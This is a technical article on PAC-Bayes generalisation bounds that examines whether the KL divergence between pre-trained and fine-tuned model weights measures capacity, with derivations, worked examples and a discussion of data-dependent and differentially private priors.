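# Posterior-Prior Divergence as a Complexity Measure for Large Pre-trained Models, and the Limits of Its PAC-Bayes Interpretation

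## Generalisation, capacity and the problem posed by very large networks

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are inequalities from statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on the error a trained model will make on new data. The limit is the model's error on its training data plus a complexity term, which grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions over models, the prior and the posterior. The analyst must fix the prior without looking at the training data but may choose the posterior after seeing it.

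Developers train most large AI models on a very large body of general data and then adapt them to narrower work with a smaller dataset. If the prior is centred on a model's weights before adaptation and the posterior on its weights afterwards, the divergence between them seems to measure how much of the model's capacity the adaptation used. Researchers often interpret it this way, but whether they should depends on what they mean by capacity.

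### Risk and the generalisation gap

A learning algorithm receives a sample of labelled examples and returns a model. A loss function scores each prediction; the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The model's empirical risk is its average loss on the sample. Its population risk is its expected loss on a new example from the same source. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk.

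Suppose a developer trains a spam filter on 1,000 messages and it gets 20 of them wrong. Its empirical risk is 0.02. If it would get 5% of all future messages wrong, its population risk is 0.05 and its gap is 0.03. The developer can compute the empirical risk exactly but can only estimate the population risk, usually by testing the filter on messages kept out of training. A filter with a small gap can still be bad, since one that flips a coin for each message has a gap near zero and is wrong half the time.

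The gap exists because training selects a model by its score on the sample. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. The archers are the models and the trial shot is the training data. A good score on the sample is weaker evidence of a good model when the algorithm has more candidates to choose from and they differ more from each other.

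### Capacity, and bounds that say nothing

Capacity is the ability of a model class, the set of models an algorithm can choose from, to fit many different datasets. Two standard measures are the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. Each input gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and the complexity is the agreement between these labels and the model in the class that matches them best, averaged over many rounds of flips. It is close to 1 for a class that can fit any random labels.

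*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical result that the generalisation gap has a bound that holds for all models in a class at once, and tightens as the sample grows, if and only if the class has finite capacity. The result assumes that training examples and new examples come independently from one fixed distribution.

The number of adjustable parameters is only a proxy for capacity, and sometimes a poor one. Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat a textbook example, the family of curves sin(αx). It has a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to produce any pattern of signs on suitably chosen points. In neural networks, though, capacity tends to rise with the number of weights, and for a long time that number was a rough guide to the risk of overfitting.

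A correct bound is vacuous, and therefore useless, when the performance it guarantees is no better than random guessing. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, any upper bound of 90% or more on the error is vacuous. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard to models that predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. With a vocabulary of V tokens, random guessing has an error rate of 1 − 1/V and a loss of log₂ V bits per token. For 50,000 tokens, these are 99.998% and about 15.6 bits, so a non-vacuous bound for a language model may still allow a great many mistakes.

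### The random-label experiment

Parameter counts lost much of their credibility as a complexity measure in 2016. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on two versions of the same data, one with the true labels and one with random labels. In the random version, a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and there was no relation between pictures and labels to learn. The team did not retune the training settings for the random labels. The main dataset, CIFAR10, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so random guessing is 10% accurate.

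The table shows results for four networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation, two common methods of regularisation (restraints on training that discourage overfitting). All four reached 100% training accuracy with the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
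| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. They also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%. Dropout and weight decay, both meant to prevent memorisation, lowered training accuracy only to 91.18%. When the team corrupted only some of the CIFAR10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, evidently because the networks learned the remaining signal while memorising the corrupted labels.

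A theorem in the same paper helps explain the result. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, each consisting of d numbers. The experiment used 50,000 CIFAR10 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so 102,352 weights would be enough. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

Capacity measures based only on the model class cannot account for these numbers. A class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum, so the resulting bound is trivial. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the part of the class the training algorithm reaches cannot be small and simple either, because the networks could not then have fitted the random labels. With the same architecture and optimiser, the small Inception network has a gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90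 with random ones, so no single number computed from the architecture and optimiser can be close to both. The weight count also does not order the networks correctly on the true labels. The three-layer perceptron has about 5% more weights than the small Inception network, and its gap is more than three times as large.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which guarantee a small gap for every data distribution when capacity is low but do not determine the gap on a particular distribution when capacity is high. The experiment showed the need for a measure that depends on both the data and the trained model, such as the PAC-Bayes divergence. Seldin likens VC analysis to a buffet where customers pay at the door for everything on offer, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay on leaving for the dishes they took.

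Bounds based on posterior-prior divergence can still be loose. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard applications of PAC-Bayes to the weights of language models are also vacuous. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) find some positive results and meaningful negative ones on whether guarantees against overfitting apply to practical networks at all, and they regard the question as unsettled.

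### Divergence, prior and posterior

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average, over outcomes that follow Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln [Q(h) / P(h)]

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. If P gives two models, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each, and Q gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, then KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence would be zero if Q also gave each model 0.5, and ln 2, or one bit, if Q gave A a probability of 1. KL divergence is not symmetric, and KL(P‖Q) in the same example is about 0.51 nats. KL(Q‖P) is infinite if P gives zero probability to a model that has positive probability under Q.

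In a PAC-Bayes bound, each outcome h is a model, which for a neural network means a setting of all its weights. The guarantee applies to a randomised predictor that draws a new model from Q for each prediction. Because weights vary continuously, a Q that put all its probability on one setting would have infinite divergence from any smooth P. Analysts therefore usually spread both distributions around chosen weights.

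In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule determines the posterior. PAC-Bayes borrows these terms but drops both requirements. The prior can be any distribution chosen without looking at the sample used in the bound. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) calls it "an analytical device", which the learning algorithm may or may not use. The posterior can be any distribution, including one made by adding noise to the result of ordinary training. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that the name can therefore mislead, but adds that minimising certain PAC-Bayes bounds does recover a standard Bayesian procedure. Seldin points out that the posterior with the best bound is typically not the one Bayes' rule would give.

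A badly chosen prior can lead to wrong conclusions in Bayesian inference, whereas in PAC-Bayes it produces a large divergence and a loose bound that still holds.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a network learns its base weights from a broad corpus, for a language model usually by predicting the next token. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, such as medical questions or programming tasks. The displacement is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, observe that the displacement is enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model from the base model. An account of what fine-tuning did can therefore take the base weights, perhaps billions of numbers, as given.

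LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, makes the displacement easier to train and store. It freezes each chosen d × k weight matrix W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is small. The adapted layer uses W₀ + BA, up to a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Lotfi and colleagues report that LoRA can cut the trainable parameters of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000. That still leaves about 17.5 million, far more than the number of examples in many fine-tuning datasets, so the parameter count alone is still a poor reason to expect a small generalisation gap.

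### Four meanings of one question

Put P around the base weights and Q around the adapted weights. Does KL(Q‖P) measure the capacity that adaptation used?

Recent work largely takes this set-up for granted. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a distribution centred on the pre-trained model "the natural prior" and interprets the divergence as deviation from pre-trained behaviour. *FragileFlow* (2026) gives the divergence for LoRA parameters and for full fine-tuning, and in both cases it grows with the squared length of the change in the trained parameters. But the claim that the divergence measures capacity can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

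Calling the divergence a complexity measure can mean that it is a term in a mathematically valid guarantee, which requires the theorem's conditions to hold, above all that the prior P does not depend on the sample. Such a guarantee is useful if its upper bound on the risk is lower than the risk of guessing, even if the bound is far from the true risk.

The divergence can also be read as the amount of information the adapted model took from the fine-tuning data. Seldin describes it as the amount of selection based on the sample, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes it as a measure of how much the trained model depends on its data. This amount depends on the choice of prior P, even for the same adapted model. Random drift during training can also increase the divergence, although drift carries no information from the data.

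A more ambitious claim is that the divergence predicts the generalisation gap, so that the adapted model with the larger divergence will generalise worse. Choosing between models, which Ebtekar and colleagues list among the practical uses of generalisation theory, would need something like this. A valid bound does not guarantee it, because two models with bounds of 0.6 and 0.7 could have actual gaps of 0.05 and 0.02. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether models with larger divergences tend to generalise worse.

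Last, the divergence might explain why adapted models generalise. A guarantee alone does not explain this, because a developer can obtain a good one by testing a finished model on fresh data without learning why the model works. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related objection to PAC-Bayes bounds that rely on compressing the model. Such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, and they do not explain why this should hold for real problems, which is a large part of the original question.

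Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, treat pre-training as a prior and argue that a small local dataset gives fine-tuning only a small "KL budget". They use this budget to explain an earlier finding that fine-tuning such models on financial data improved them only marginally. An upper bound cannot explain this finding, because it does not limit how far training can move Q from P or prevent the result from predicting well. Past a certain distance, the theorem simply gives no useful guarantee. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin acknowledge that the narrow spread of the prior around the pre-trained weights is an assumption, which their benchmark does not estimate.

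## How the divergence enters the bound and why it can be read as capacity

For a model fixed before the sample is collected, the gap between population risk and empirical risk is only sampling error, and an elementary concentration inequality bounds it. A PAC-Bayes proof extends that inequality to every posterior at once, which adds the divergence to the bound. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) does this in four steps: it applies a concentration inequality to one model, averages over the prior, changes from the prior to the posterior, and applies Markov's inequality.

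Let the sample S consist of n independent examples, and let every loss lie between 0 and 1. R(h) is the population risk of a model h, and R̂(h) is its empirical risk. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the averages of these risks over models drawn from Q. The guarantee may fail for an unlucky sample, with probability at most δ, which the analyst chooses.

### The derivation

Take one model h, fixed in advance. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent numbers, so it is rarely far from R(h). Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. For any λ > 0,

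E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))] ≤ exp(λ²/8n)

where E_S is the average over all the samples that might have been drawn. A larger λ gives large gaps more weight in this average. For this single model, it follows that R(h) is at most R̂(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.039.

That margin does not cover a trained model, because training picks h by its score on the same sample. If the class has M models, requiring the inequality to hold for all of them at once changes ln(1/δ) to ln(M/δ). Alquier attributes the ln M term to having to learn which of M predictors is best. For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the margin rises only to 0.062. But for Alquier's example of a small network with 1,000,100 weights, each +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images, the margin is several times larger than the worst possible error, and if the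 weights vary continuously, M is infinite.

PAC-Bayes replaces the count of models with a prior. Average both sides of Hoeffding's inequality over models drawn from P. The right side stays the same, since it does not depend on h. On the left, swap the order of the two averages:

E_S[Z] ≤ exp(λ²/8n), where Z = E_{h∼P}[exp(λ(R(h) − R̂(h)))]

This swap is the step that requires P to be independent of the sample, because it treats P(h) as a constant while the sample varies. If P could change with the sample, it might give the most weight each time to the models with the luckiest scores. Z could then be large on average even though every fixed model satisfies Hoeffding's inequality. A prior that depends on the data therefore needs a different theorem, with extra conditions or an extra penalty.

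The posterior comes in through a formula that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved in general form. For any bounded function f of the model,

ln E_{h∼P}[exp f(h)] = max over Q of { E_{h∼Q}[f(h)] − KL(Q‖P) }

Suppose P gives models A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and f is 2 for A and 0 for B. The left side is ln((e² + 1)/2), or 1.434. A posterior that gives A 0.9 has an average f of 1.8 and a divergence of 0.368, which leaves 1.432. One that gives A all the probability reaches 2 − 0.693 = 1.307. No posterior exceeds 1.434, because moving probability towards high values of f also increases the divergence. With f(h) = λ(R(h) − R̂(h)), the formula implies that, for every Q,

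λ(R(Q) − R̂(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln Z

Only Z remains to be controlled. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity is more than 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, ln Z is at most λ²/8n + ln(1/δ). Substituting this and dividing by λ gives the bound:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/λ + λ/8n

The size of Z depends on the sample and P, but not on Q. The bound therefore holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the analyst may choose Q after seeing the sample.

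### Catoni's linear form and McAllester's square-root form

The inequality just derived is Catoni's linear form, which Alquier takes from a 2003 preprint by Olivier Catoni. The analyst has to fix λ in advance. The best value, √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), depends on Q and hence on the sample. One remedy is to try several values of λ and replace ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ), where k is the number of values. Another is to use a form that has no λ, such as David McAllester's square-root form:

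R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n)

McAllester published a bound for countable classes in 1998 and a general one in 1999, after a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson had opened the subject. Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, give the bound in the version above and note that a third form, due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, is tighter:

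kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

Here kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the divergence between two coins with probabilities q and p of landing heads. The proof is similar, with n·kl in place of λ(R − R̂). The term ln(2√n) comes from Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, where it replaces an earlier ln(2n). With 10,000 examples, this change lowers the failure probability for the same bound from 1/100 to below 1/10,000. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step of the proof, and also shows that no proof of this kind can remove the √n.

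The square-root form follows from the kl form by Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)² (*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, 2026). *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) derives McAllester's bound, the Langford-Seeger bound and a later bound by Catoni from one theorem by changing the convex function that compares the empirical and population risks. The choice of form matters most when the empirical risk is zero, because the complexity term then shrinks like 1/n in the kl form but only like 1/√n in the square-root form.

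All three forms bound the average risk of models drawn from Q. Alquier also proves a version of the linear form for a developer who draws one model from Q and keeps it. That version replaces the divergence, which is the average of ln[Q(h)/P(h)] over Q, with the value of ln[Q(h)/P(h)] at the model drawn.

### The posterior with the smallest linear bound

For a fixed prior and a fixed λ, one posterior minimises Catoni's linear form. It is the Gibbs posterior,

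Q(h) ∝ P(h) exp(−λR̂(h))

which multiplies each model's prior probability by a factor that falls with its training error. A small λ keeps Q close to P, while a large λ concentrates Q on the models that fit best. The result follows from the Donsker-Varadhan formula with f(h) = −λR̂(h), and the same formula gives the minimum:

R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = −(1/λ) ln E_{h∼P}[exp(−λR̂(h))]

The right side depends only on how much prior probability lies at each level of training error. So two model classes with the same distribution of training errors under P have the same best bound, even if their architectures differ. *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds.

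### Choosing from a list, sending a message, weighing evidence

The case for reading the divergence as capacity starts with a countable class. If Q puts all its probability on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as Younes (2025) notes in *Introduction to Machine Learning*. The result is the Occam bound. In its sharpest version, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a weighted count of the models,

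R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

A uniform prior over M models gives ln M, the classical complexity term for a finite class. With any other prior, the term depends on which model training returns. In the earlier example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, if P gives one classifier a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally, the margin is 0.043 when training returns that classifier and 0.064 when it returns any other. Under the uniform prior, the margin is 0.062 for all of them. So even an enormous class that can fit random labels does not make the bound loose for a model to which P gave a high probability. P cannot give every model a high probability, however, because the probabilities add up to 1.

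The same idea applies to continuous weights. If Q is P restricted to some region of weight space, the divergence is ln(1/P(region)). If one draw in a million from P lands in the region, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Maurer accordingly describes the divergence as the information gained in specialising from P to Q.

In coding terms, the divergence is the length of a message. A code that uses L(h) bits for model h corresponds to a prior of about 2^(−L(h)), so ln(1/P(h)) is the description length in nats. The minimum description length principle selects the model that minimises the description length of the model plus that of the data given the model. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) applies this principle to networks instead of penalising the size of the weights, because small weights can still hold a lot of information in their later digits.

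Sending exact real-valued weights would take infinitely many digits. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp avoided this by making the weights noisy, and their "bits-back" argument shows why noise shortens the message. Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under P, and 64 of them work equally well. Sending one value takes 10 bits, but the sender can use the choice among the 64 to encode 6 bits of another message, which the receiver recovers after working out Q. The net length is 4 bits, which equals the divergence of a uniform posterior over the 64 values from a uniform prior over all 1,024. For a general Q, as *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) explains, the net length for the weights is KL(Q‖P) nats. Noise helps only while it does little harm to the predictions, and the receiver must know the prior. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017)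 adds that the scheme is often impractical, so the divergence is usually an ideal length rather than the size of an actual file.

Bayesian inference leads to the same quantity by a different route. The evidence is the probability that the models, weighted by the prior, gave to the observed data. Its logarithm splits exactly into two parts:

ln(evidence) = average log-likelihood under the Bayesian posterior − KL(posterior‖prior)

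Suppose model A gives a coin a 0.9 chance of landing heads, model B gives it 0.5, and the prior gives the two models equal probability. After three heads, the evidence is (0.729 + 0.125)/2 = 0.427, and its logarithm is −0.851. The posterior probability of A is 0.854. The average log-likelihood under the posterior is −0.574, and the posterior's divergence from the prior is 0.277. Subtracting the divergence from the average log-likelihood gives the log evidence, −0.851, so the score used in Bayesian model comparison increases with fit and decreases with divergence.

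*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior, and minimising the bound is the same as maximising the evidence. However, log-likelihood losses are generally unbounded, so the theorem needs further assumptions. For losses between 0 and 1, setting λ = n in the linear form leaves a constant term of 1/8 that no amount of data removes. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) also points out that the evidence contains the divergence itself, while McAllester's bound contains its square root. For a divergence of 10,000 nats and 500,000 examples, the penalty per example is 0.02 in the evidence and 0.1 in the bound, so the two criteria can rank the same models differently.

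### Two worked examples

Picard-Weibel and colleagues consider a class of only two predictors. On a sample of 500 examples, one makes no mistakes and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a probability of 0.5, δ is 0.05, and λ is 100 in the notation used above. The Gibbs posterior puts all but about 2 × 10⁻²² of its probability on the perfect predictor, so its divergence is almost exactly ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Catoni's bound adds up as follows:

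| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk, R̂(Q) | 0.000 |
| Divergence, KL(Q‖P)/λ | 0.007 |
| Confidence, ln(1/δ)/λ | 0.030 |
| Remaining term, λ/8n | 0.025 |
| Total | 0.062 |

The average training error under the prior was 0.25, so a choice with a small divergence has produced a much better guarantee. Most of the 0.062 does not come from the divergence. If the prior instead puts all its probability on a single predictor with a training error of 0.1, the divergence is zero but the bound is 0.155, so the smallest divergence does not always give the best guarantee. The bound also depends on the form of the inequality. For the same posterior and the same 0.69 nats, the square-root form gives 0.087 and the kl form gives 0.015.

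In a larger example, a developer has 500,000 examples and is willing to accept a complexity term of 0.1, or ten percentage points of error. The square-root form then requires

KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ≤ 2n × 0.1² = 10,000

With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 10, leaving about 9,990 nats for the divergence. That is 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. A rank-8 LoRA correction to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes up 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, more than 70 times as much. Noisy weights and compression can both reduce the number of bits needed, and many bounds for language models rely on compression.

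The budget is proportional to the number of examples and to the square of the complexity term. With 500,000 examples, reducing the term from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves about 90 nats, or 16 bytes. With 5,000 examples, a more typical size for a fine-tuning dataset, a term of 0.1 allows about 17 bytes. The kl form allows a larger budget when the model makes no training errors. For 500,000 examples and a guaranteed error of at most 10%, it allows about 9.5 kilobytes.

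### Why a large divergence does not prove overfitting

The complexity term is only an upper limit on the gap, so it need not be close to the gap or proportional to it. Alquier cites Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, who obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in 2017. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their bounds on the error were between 0.16 and 0.22, while the actual error was about 0.03.

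Similar divergences also do not imply similar gaps. Casado and colleagues trained one CIFAR10 network on the true labels and another on shuffled labels. The gaps between training and test accuracy were 15.6 and 89.9 percentage points, but the weight vectors had similar lengths, 304 and 311. If P is centred on zero and Q has the same spread around both networks, the part of the divergence that comes from distance grows with the squared length and differs by only about 5%. Distance from the centre of the prior therefore did not distinguish learning from memorisation. The full divergences could differ more, because a network that tolerates less noise needs a narrower Q and so has a larger divergence.

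The divergence can also be large when there is no overfitting at all. Imagine an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model, to which P gave a probability of one in a million. The divergence is 13.8 nats for every sample, yet the average gap is exactly zero, since the data had no influence on the choice. Alquier gives an identity, due to Catoni, that covers the general case. Averaged over samples, the divergence is the sum of two terms:

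E_S[KL(Q‖P)] = I(h; S) + KL(Q̄‖P)

I(h; S), the mutual information between the model and the sample, measures how much the model depends on the data. KL(Q̄‖P), where Q̄ is the posterior averaged over all possible samples, measures only how poorly the prior matches what the algorithm usually produces. We cannot compute the mutual information from a single sample because it depends on the unknown data distribution, so we cannot tell how much of a measured divergence is due to a poor prior.

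Experiments with codes for deep networks show how large the excess can be. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) compared variational codes, whose length includes the divergence, with a simple incremental code, in which the sender transmits the labels in batches and retrains the network on the batches already sent. The variational codes were much longer, even though they were designed to be as short as possible. The incremental code compressed the data well, so the networks had found real regularities in it, and the variational codes were long because of the coding method.

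## What the prior must satisfy, and whether pre-trained weights can serve

A prior close to the result of training keeps the divergence small. Base weights are a natural centre for such a prior, since fine-tuning starts from them and they already encode much about language or images. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states the condition under which PAC-Bayes theorems permit this choice, which is that the prior must be independent of the sample used to compute the empirical risk.

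### When a checkpoint is independent of the sample

Under this condition, the prior may depend on the architecture, the random initialisation, any amount of other data, and even the unknown distribution that generates the examples. A distribution centred on a pre-trained checkpoint is therefore a valid prior if pre-training never used the fine-tuning sample. The pre-training corpus need not resemble the fine-tuning data, although a very different corpus will probably lead to a larger divergence.

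If the corpus contained the sample, the proof fails at the step that swaps its two averages, because different samples would produce different base weights and so a different P. Suppose a sample has 1,000 examples with coin flips for labels, pre-training has memorised them, and P puts all its probability on the resulting model. This model makes no mistakes on the sample and is wrong half the time on new examples. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 155, the average of Z over samples should be at most about 20, but here Z exceeds 10³³ for every sample. If the developer does no fine-tuning, Q equals P and the divergence is zero. Catoni's linear form then gives an upper limit of 3.9% for an error rate of 50%.

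The prior can also depend on the fine-tuning sample without any copied text, for example if a developer compares 100 checkpoints on the sample and centres the prior on the best one. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2006) proves that an analyst may choose among J priors after seeing the sample by adding ln J to the divergence. Adding 4.6 nats therefore accounts for the choice among 100 checkpoints, provided that pre-training did not use the sample for any of them.

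The condition is hard to check for public datasets, because a corpus collected from the web may include them and outsiders often cannot search it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* raises this problem by using a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to assign prior probabilities to prompts for detecting hate speech. The prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" has a divergence of 39.6 nats if the model starts from an empty text, and 26.9 nats if it starts from a short introduction that names the task. The introduction is legitimate prior knowledge, since it describes the task without using examples. The best prompt had an error bound of 0.468 from only 160 examples, and a test error of 0.112.

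The examples came from ETHOS, a public dataset of online comments, and the paper does not discuss whether Gemini was trained on it. If it was, the problem would affect more than the prior, because Gemini also makes the predictions. Even for one prompt fixed in advance, the error on memorised comments would be a poor estimate of the error on new ones.

### Splitting the data

When the prior has used part of the sample, the simplest repair is to leave that part out of the bound. The analyst learns the prior from one part, S₁, and computes the empirical risk on the other, S₂, which has n₂ examples. The kl form becomes

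kl(R̂₂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ)] / n₂

where P₁ is the learned prior and R̂₂ is the empirical risk on S₂. The posterior may still use all the data. Ambroladze and colleagues acknowledge that this can look like cheating, but the theorem covers every posterior, and only the prior has to be independent of S₂. The cost is a smaller sample in the denominator. If half the data goes into the prior, the numerator has to fall by more than half before the complexity term improves.

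Splitting the fine-tuning data can sometimes also help when the pre-training corpus contained some of it. A developer who can identify those examples can compute the bound from the others alone. This works if examples entered the corpus regardless of their content, so that the remaining ones still represent the task. Searching for exact copies may not be enough, because it misses paraphrases.

Alquier credits the idea of splitting the data to Matthias Seeger, and notes that Catoni later used it to prove bounds for compression schemes. Ambroladze and colleagues applied it to support vector machines, which separate two classes with a plane in a high-dimensional space. They replaced the standard prior, a Gaussian centred on zero, with one centred along the direction of a classifier trained on part of the data. The divergence then became half the squared distance between the centres of the prior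 and the posterior. On Ringnorm, an artificial dataset, learning the prior from half the training data and trying ten distances between its centre and zero lowered the average bound from 0.212 to 0.109. The test error was about 0.026. With only one distance, the bound rose to 0.265, so a learned prior can give a worse bound than an uninformed one if its centre is at the wrong distance from zero.

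*PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) also avoids the split. It centres the prior on an average over the data distribution, which is legitimate because that average does not depend on the sample. The analyst cannot compute this centre, but can estimate it from the sample and add a margin to the divergence for the estimation error. The margin is small because the average of many examples is usually close to its expected value. The weights of a deep network are not a simple average, so this argument does not apply to them directly.

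*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for deep networks, some problems require a learned prior. If the data are not split, the prior with the smallest expected divergence is Q̄, the posterior averaged over all possible samples. The paper constructs a problem with 100 training examples in which even this ideal prior gives a vacuous linear bound. The inputs are mostly noise, and the learning algorithm takes larger steps at first, so noise from the early examples dominates the final weights. A prior learned from the first 24 examples accounts for much of that noise, and the bound falls to about 0.15.

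The same group trained networks on MNIST and centred the posterior on the final weights. Their best bound was about 11%, compared with 46% for the previous best published bound. They also trained a network to minimise the bound directly. With a prior centred on random initial weights, the average bound was 0.303 and the test error was 0.116. When they learned the prior from 70% of the data, the bound fell to 0.031 and the test error to 0.022.

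Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, combined learned priors with training objectives derived from tighter forms of the inequality. They call this self-certified learning because the whole dataset trains the predictor and part of it also certifies the predictor, potentially without a separate test set. Their risk certificate was 1.55% for a convolutional network on MNIST and 16.67% for a 15-layer network on CIFAR10, where the prior was learned from 70% of the data.

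### Differentially private priors

Another repair lets the prior use the whole sample but limits the influence of each example. A randomised algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one example in its input multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, proved that if such an algorithm chooses the prior P_S from the sample, then

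kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ)] / n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

The proof starts with the probability that the ordinary bound would fail if the prior were independent of the sample. Privacy limits how much the prior's actual dependence on the sample can increase that probability, and the terms in ε account for the increase.

The term ε²/2 does not shrink as the sample grows. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the terms in ε add 0.0056 to the right side when ε = 0.1 and 0.506 when ε = 1. At ε = 1, a model with no training errors and zero divergence would still have an error bound of about 40%. Dziugaite and Roy note that the best ε is often much less than one, which is hard to achieve with a prior that also fits the data well.

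One model drawn from a Gibbs posterior is private enough if λ is small relative to n, but exact sampling from it is intractable for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy used a noisy version of gradient descent whose output distribution approaches the Gibbs posterior over time, and proved that a bound still holds if the two distributions are close enough. They could not measure how close they were. Their bounds on MNIST were loose, at 0.21 for a classifier with a test error of 0.12 and 0.65 for one with a test error of 0.06.

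The theorem would also cover a contaminated checkpoint if pre-training were differentially private with respect to the fine-tuning examples. Duplicates make this harder. If the corpus contains ten copies of each example, the ε for replacing all ten can be ten times the ε for replacing one, so a total ε of 0.1 requires an ε of 0.01 per copy.

### How much probability the prior must give to good models

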